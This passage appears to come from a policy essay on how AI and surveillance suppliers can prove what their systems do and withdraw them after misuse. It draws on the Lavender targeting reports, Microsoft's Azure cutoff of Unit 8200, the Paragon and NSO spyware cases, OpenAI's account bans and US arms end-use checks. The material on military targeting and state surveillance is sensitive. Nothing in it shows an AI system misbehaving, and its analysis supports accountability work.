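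In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers were often a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, in +972 Magazine, adds that the officers knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. It also stresses that Lavender is not a fully autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes.

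The IDF rejects this description. In its response to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack, and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The six intelligence officers behind the report are anonymous, and Meyer could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Separately, Human Rights Watch found in 2024 that four digital tools the IDF was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

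If the officers' account is accurate, every approval would have passed the check had the army used Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes. The boxes would have recorded that a real officer at the right console gave the order before the weapon fired. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, that officer would have approved 3,700 people by mistake.

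The record would at least show the 20 seconds, which the public now has only from anonymous sources. But if the army's account is accurate, analysts had done the real examination earlier, at another desk, and a record of only the last few moments would make a careful process look careless. The sealed record therefore has to cover the analysts' work on the target, including which files they opened and when.

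Refusals may be more informative than time. If one target in ten is wrong and the officer catches every mistake, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

or about one in 38,000. A log with hundreds of approvals and no refusals would be strong evidence that nobody was checking the machine's choices, unless someone had already weeded out the mistakes. A refusal rate of 10% would prove much less, because an officer could reach it by rejecting every tenth name unread.

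Gubrud and Altmann require more than the commander's approval. The commander must be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. An inspector could use a good record to check whether the commander had opened the original intelligence, but no record could establish whether the commander had thought about it.

### What the drone service could prove

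The table shows how these methods apply to the drone footage. The rows apply to any of the three customers, except the last, which concerns the military customer.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded the approved detector and filter | Attestation report | That the filter works, and that the server's owner hasn't extracted the signing key |
| The detector produced these points from this frame | Cryptographic proof, or running the frame again | Who is in the frame, and whether it came from this flight |
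| Nobody has changed the log since last night | Linked hashes, with the newest one held by an auditor | That the log was complete and true last night |
| Every flight is in the log | Motor hours, air traffic records, witnesses | Flights by unregistered drones, or with another copy of the detector |
| The flight was a search for a missing person | Case number, confirmed by whoever reported the person missing | That the operator didn't also follow somebody else |
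| The points went only to the rescue team's map | Attestation of the map program, list of recipients | That nobody copied the points from the screen into another system |
| An officer chose each target | Sealed record from console and weapon | That the officer exercised any judgement |

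## Finding a breach and withdrawing the system

A supplier without sealed logs or signed hardware reports usually learns of a breach from somebody else, such as a journalist, a researcher or another company. It then has to decide what to switch off knowing only some of the facts, while the customer may be moving the evidence.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. A later Guardian article, reprinted as the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, said that a Dutch data centre held the collection, which was as large as 8,000 terabytes. Officers could replay and analyse the mobile calls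 of an entire population. Intelligence sources said the army had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

Microsoft had examined its Israeli military business months earlier. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents had found no breach of its terms. It also said that it can't see what customers do on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does in other companies' clouds. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own machines, so neither limit explains how it missed them.

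A second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, began on 15 August. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told staff that the review had covered the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. The reviewers never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to read customers' content in such investigations. They could still confirm from Microsoft's business records that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. On 25 September, 50 days after the first article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

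Microsoft's promise not to open customers' files is reasonable, because a cloud company that did so after every accusation would endanger hospitals, law firms and newspapers. But the promise also means that Microsoft can confirm misuse reported by others more easily than it can detect misuse itself.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by September. Sources told the Guardian that it took them out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and Microsoft has said only that the customer now stores the data with another provider. If the plan went ahead, the surveillance continued without Microsoft.

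The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) accuses Microsoft of helping the ministry transfer the data. Its complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator, described in The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), includes screenshots from whistleblowers. The ICCL says that they show Microsoft raising the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer, and that the transfer began the day after the Guardian's article. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the transfer "in no way impeded" its investigation. The regulator was still assessing the complaint in December 2025.

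Microsoft's reply is true of an investigation that was never going to open the files, but a court or regulator might have wanted to. The transfer would also have been hard to overlook. Moving 8,000 terabytes in the eight days before the review began would take

8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 691,200 seconds ≈ 93 gigabits per second

A supplier can notice traffic on that scale without knowing what it contains, and can decline to raise a limit without switching anything off.

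Microsoft kept much of its relationship with Israel, including its cybersecurity work and the ministry's Office and Windows licences. The ICCL also alleges that Azure hosts important parts of Al Minasseq, a system it calls central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the earlier findings. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the terms. The company also promised stricter checks before national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, and a channel for anonymous reports. The summary doesn't mention the departure of Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel. The Israeli newspaper Globes linked his departure to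 an inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. If the subsidiary hadn't been open, headquarters lacked information that some Microsoft employees may have had. Security clearances can make this problem worse, since they may forbid engineers to tell their employer what the customer is doing.

### Paragon and the Italian logs

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company, sells governments Graphite, a program that breaks into phones. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that somebody had targeted them with it. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and two activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, whose organisation rescues migrants at sea. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence services were both Paragon customers.

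Paragon and the two services suspended the Italian systems on 14 February. That date comes from COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee, as cited in TechCrunch's *Researchers confirm two journalists were hacked with Paragon spyware* (2025). Accounts differ on who ended the contract. Paragon said it offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and terminated the contracts when they declined, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. The department that oversees the intelligence services confirmed that it had refused, calling the proposed checks "invasive practices, unverifiable in scope, results and method" and saying they would not meet national security requirements. But COPASIR concluded that the Italian services had ended the contract themselves, according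 to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025).

Paragon also changed its explanation. On 19 June, ten days after blaming the customer's refusal of a check, it cited "suspected misuse that exceeded the usage conditions" in the contract, according to LaPresse's *Spyware case Paragon for questions about journalist surveillance ask Italy* (2025). The two reasons are compatible, because refusing a check invites suspicion. But a supplier can prove a refusal much more easily than misuse, which is a good argument for making refusal itself a breach.

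The missing evidence was in two sets of records on the Italian services' premises: a database of targets, which the services can delete from and Paragon can't read, and an audit log of every operation, which COPASIR said the customer can't alter. The committee searched the databases for Cancellato's number and didn't find it. Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital rights group, objects that whoever controls a server can tamper with its log, even if the software provides no way to do so. The committee carried out its inspection on 7 May, 96 days after the story broke. An independent forensic examination might have settled the matter, as might a log that sent its newest hash to an outside auditor every night. Sending the hash would have spared Italy from letting a foreign company look through its intelligence files.

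Later findings supported Cancellato without identifying the attacker. In June 2025, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto published *Graphite Caught*, a forensic analysis of the phones of two other journalists targeted with Graphite. One was Ciro Pellegrino, also of Fanpage. The attack on the other, whom the laboratory did not name, was in January and early February, before the Italian systems were switched off. In March 2026, Italian prosecutors announced that their own examination had confirmed the hacking of Cancellato's phone but was inconclusive about Pellegrino's, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai in *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*. Another government could have been responsible, because Paragon's contracts did not bar its foreign customers from targeting Italian numbers.

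Paragon could presumably narrow this down, but a year after the investigations opened, it had not answered the prosecutors' formal request for information, sent through the Israeli government. Franceschi-Bicchierai suggests the Israeli government may have intervened. Paragon meanwhile had an active contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

COPASIR also concluded that the services had targeted Casarini and Caccia lawfully, over their alleged role in illegal immigration. A supplier that forbids only unlawful targeting would have to accept that conclusion or dispute the parliamentary committee's reading of Italian law.

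### NSO's anonymous customers

NSO Group, another Israeli company, licenses its Pegasus spyware to governments only for use against serious crime and terrorism. It reports that it suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, it says, it opened three investigations, cut off one customer and made another accept measures such as human rights training and closer monitoring. It also says it turned down more than $20 million of new business that year over human rights concerns.

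NSO named none of these customers, so outsiders can't check its figures. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, points out that NSO's report on 2025 gives no numbers for customers it rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated. NSO was trying to enter the US market at the time. In February 2025, Amnesty International found that Pegasus had been used against two Serbian journalists. According to The Record, this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented such targeting in Serbia. Outsiders can't tell from NSO's figures whether a Serbian customer was among those it cut off.

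The strongest action against NSO was a lawsuit that WhatsApp filed in October 2019, after NSO used its service to reach about 1,400 phones that year. A federal judge in California found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded more than $167 million in damages, which Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) called a "momentous win". In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. In June 2026, WhatsApp said NSO was targeting it again and that it would ask the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026).

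WhatsApp did not have to show that any customer had broken NSO's licence, because its complaint was about the intrusion into its own service. That made the case easier to win, but the injunction protects only one app, and spyware can reach a phone in other ways. The people spied on have had less success. The Citizen Lab's *Spyware litigation tracker* reports that a US court dismissed a suit by Hanan Elatr, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, for lack of jurisdiction, and that she lost her appeal in May 2025. In Europe, only Greece has convicted anyone over such spyware. A court there convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sells a rival product, in February 2026, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Their sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified the officials who ordered the surveillance.

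### OpenAI's closed accounts

OpenAI can read what users send to its hosted models, and it found its cases itself. In February 2025, it closed accounts whose users had debugged a tool for spotting demonstrations. It identified them because the users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese office hours, seemed to type their prompts by hand and had pasted in sales material describing the tool's purpose. The tool itself appeared to run on other companies' models, including Meta's Llama, so closing the accounts stopped the developers from using them for help but did not disable the tool.

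In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned further accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help planning a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI could see the plans, but it couldn't tell from the prompts alone whether anyone had built the systems.

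In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The reports also described the harassment of dissidents abroad, and OpenAI's investigators matched some of it to real posts online. Because the account stayed open for a while, OpenAI got much better evidence than the first request had provided. A supplier that closes accounts at the first alert will lose some of this kind of evidence, though waiting is hard to justify once a particular person is in danger.

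### Checks on exported weapons

Arms exporters have worked on the same problem for much longer. Since 1990, under the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, embassy staff have contacted or visited foreign buyers of American military equipment to check whether the order is genuine, whether the goods arrived and whether the user named on the licence has them. The department completes several hundred checks a year, covering roughly 1% of licence applications, and in a typical year it classes about a fifth as unfavourable. An unfavourable result can mean that goods are missing, that the buyer won't cooperate or that a company involved isn't on the licence. Officials choose the suspicious cases to check, so the unfavourable rate for all exports is presumably much lower.

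Auditors have found that end-use checks are better at locating equipment than at finding out how it is used. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's parallel programme, Golden Sentry, in Central America in 2022 and found that it was not designed to detect misuse. In 2018, Guatemalan forces had driven US-supplied jeeps around the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, apparently to intimidate it, though the intended recipients still had all of the jeeps. Another of the office's 2022 reports found no evidence that the Pentagon or the State Department had investigated possible misuse of American equipment by Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates in Yemen.

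Even counting equipment is difficult in a war. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine.

A count is even less useful for AI, because a model could have searched a million faces that morning without leaving its server, whereas a missile still in its bunker hasn't hit anyone. Checking before delivery does work for AI, since a supplier can then refuse a doubtful buyer without interrupting a system already in use.

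### The five cases side by side

| Case | What the supplier could see | Who raised the alarm | Time to action | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Storage volumes, use of AI services, its own emails; it chose not to read content | Journalists and their sources | 50 days from article to announcement | Some storage and AI services | Other Microsoft services; probably the surveillance, on another cloud |
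| Paragon and Italy | No target data; the logs were on the customer's premises | WhatsApp | About two weeks to suspension; end of contract disputed | Graphite at both Italian services | Paragon's other contracts; the dispute over who hacked the journalists |
| NSO | Unclear from outside; its published figures don't identify customers | WhatsApp, Amnesty and other researchers | Six years from WhatsApp's lawsuit to the injunction | Access for a few unnamed customers; use of WhatsApp, on paper | Sales of Pegasus; attacks on WhatsApp users, according to WhatsApp |
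| OpenAI | Prompts and answers | Its own investigators | Unclear; some users had already had help | The accounts | Tools that ran on other models |
| US arms exports | Licence papers; the equipment, during a visit | Embassy staff and auditors | Varies; many inventories overdue | Some licences and shipments | Misuse by the approved user |

OpenAI was the only supplier here that routinely examined its customers' requests, and the only one that found the misuse without outside help. The other cases came to light through a leak, a forensic laboratory or a visit. When suppliers withdrew their systems, customers mostly moved the forbidden use to another supplier or continued it with tools they already had. Withdrawal still delays the customer and costs it money, but a supplier shouldn't assume that closing an account ends the surveillance.

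### A procedure for suspension

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* contains the most detailed published rules for this situation. A researcher who has left Google DeepMind drafted the proposal with Google in mind. Under the proposal, the supplier would keep the ability to suspend AI services within 72 hours of a "reasonable basis to believe" that a violation has occurred. If the customer obstructs monitoring or an audit, the supplier would suspend services within 15 days unless access is restored. A confirmed violation would be grounds for ending the contract.

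The Azure case exposes two gaps. The proposal exempts general-purpose storage, so it would have covered Unit 8200's use of AI services but not the recordings themselves. And if the ICCL is right that the transfer began within a day, even 72 hours would have been too slow to keep the evidence in place. A better procedure would separate preserving evidence from suspending the service, and start with the evidence. For the hosted drone detector, it could work like this:

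1. **Trigger.** The contract lists what starts a case: a specific report from outside, a report from an employee, repeated alerts on one account, a missing record, or a refused audit. A single classifier alert doesn't count, since most of those are false.
2. **Preserve, within hours.** The supplier copies its own billing records, access logs and messages about the customer, stops their automatic deletion and gives an outside auditor a hash of the copy. It leaves transfer limits where they are and tells the customer to keep its flight logs. Nobody opens the footage yet.
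3. **Restrict, within 72 hours.** If the suspicion holds up, the supplier turns off the narrowest function that would stop the harm. For a police unit accused of following demonstrators, that means the export of points to other programs, while the detector keeps working on the supplier's own map.
4. **Hear the customer, within 15 days.** The customer sees the allegation and as much of the evidence as the supplier can show without exposing a source. It can answer with a case number, a flight log or a witness. If it refuses the agreed audit, the restriction stays.
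5. **Decide.** The supplier restores the service, keeps the restriction or ends the contract, and gives written reasons.
6. **Publish.** The supplier reports what it did, including the cases in which it was wrong.

The appeal needs a decision-maker who neither sold the contract nor ordered the suspension. The Google proposal has a seven-member review body, with at least four members from AI research, and members must stand aside from their own team's deals. The body only advises and the chief executive can overrule it, but the company's AI employees get a yearly report on how often this happens. An employee can also ask for a project's status and refuse to keep working on one that leadership has approved against the body's findings. These measures put some pressure on leadership, but the proposal keeps the body's deliberations and findings under legal privilege, so the public would learn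 only what the company chose to release.

NSO dropped the numbers from its reports in a year when it wanted new customers, which shows the risk of relying on voluntary publication. The contract should therefore require the supplier to publish each year how many cases it opened, how long each took, what it switched off and how many suspensions it reversed. The supplier should also name the customer after a confirmed breach, unless a court or a specific secrecy law forbids it. A supplier that negotiates for these terms before signing will lose some customers, probably including the ones it would most need to name.

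### Cutting off a lawful user

A supplier that suspends service too readily can also do serious harm. When the Starshield speed cap appeared without warning, Ukraine's interceptor drones lost their connection while chasing Russian ones. Switching off Graphite in Italy also stopped any lawful investigation that depended on it. An enemy could leak forged evidence of a breach so that a supplier switches off an army's systems at a moment that suits the enemy.

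The supplier can weigh the two dangers explicitly. Let *p* be the probability that the use is forbidden, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the measure would do if it isn't. The measure is worth taking when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is 20 on a common scale. Refusing to raise a transfer limit hardly hurts an innocent customer, so *C* might be 1, and a probability of 5% is enough. Stopping the detector halfway through a search for a lost child might have a *C* of 100, which requires a probability of 83%. These numbers are invented, and nobody will agree on the real ones, but the calculation shows why the first steps should need much less evidence than the last. It also shows why Microsoft could have refused to raise the transfer limits on 7 August without having decided whether the Guardian was right.

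The supplier can reduce *C* further by choosing when the withdrawal takes effect. It can let a flight finish and block the next one, or give a rescue service a day to move to another detector. It can also let a named duty officer keep the service running in an emergency by signing a statement of the reason, which the auditor reads afterwards. A dishonest customer will sometimes abuse this exception, but each signed statement gives the auditor a name and a claim to check.

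Withdrawing a weapons system is harder, because wrongly leaving it on or wrongly shutting it down can kill people, and the supplier knows least about what is happening. If a targeting system is attacking people without the human approval its contract requires, letting it finish the mission may be the worst option. If the approvals are real and only the log has failed, a sudden shutdown could leave soldiers undefended. The supplier and the army should agree beforehand on a fallback, such as a mode that still displays incoming threats but no longer proposes targets. The Google proposal keeps targeting and surveillance off air-gapped networks, because the supplier couldn't switch a system to such a mode there. It allows only narrower models on those networks, under licences that expire after 12 months, so the supplier makes its decision at a renewal date both sides know in advance.
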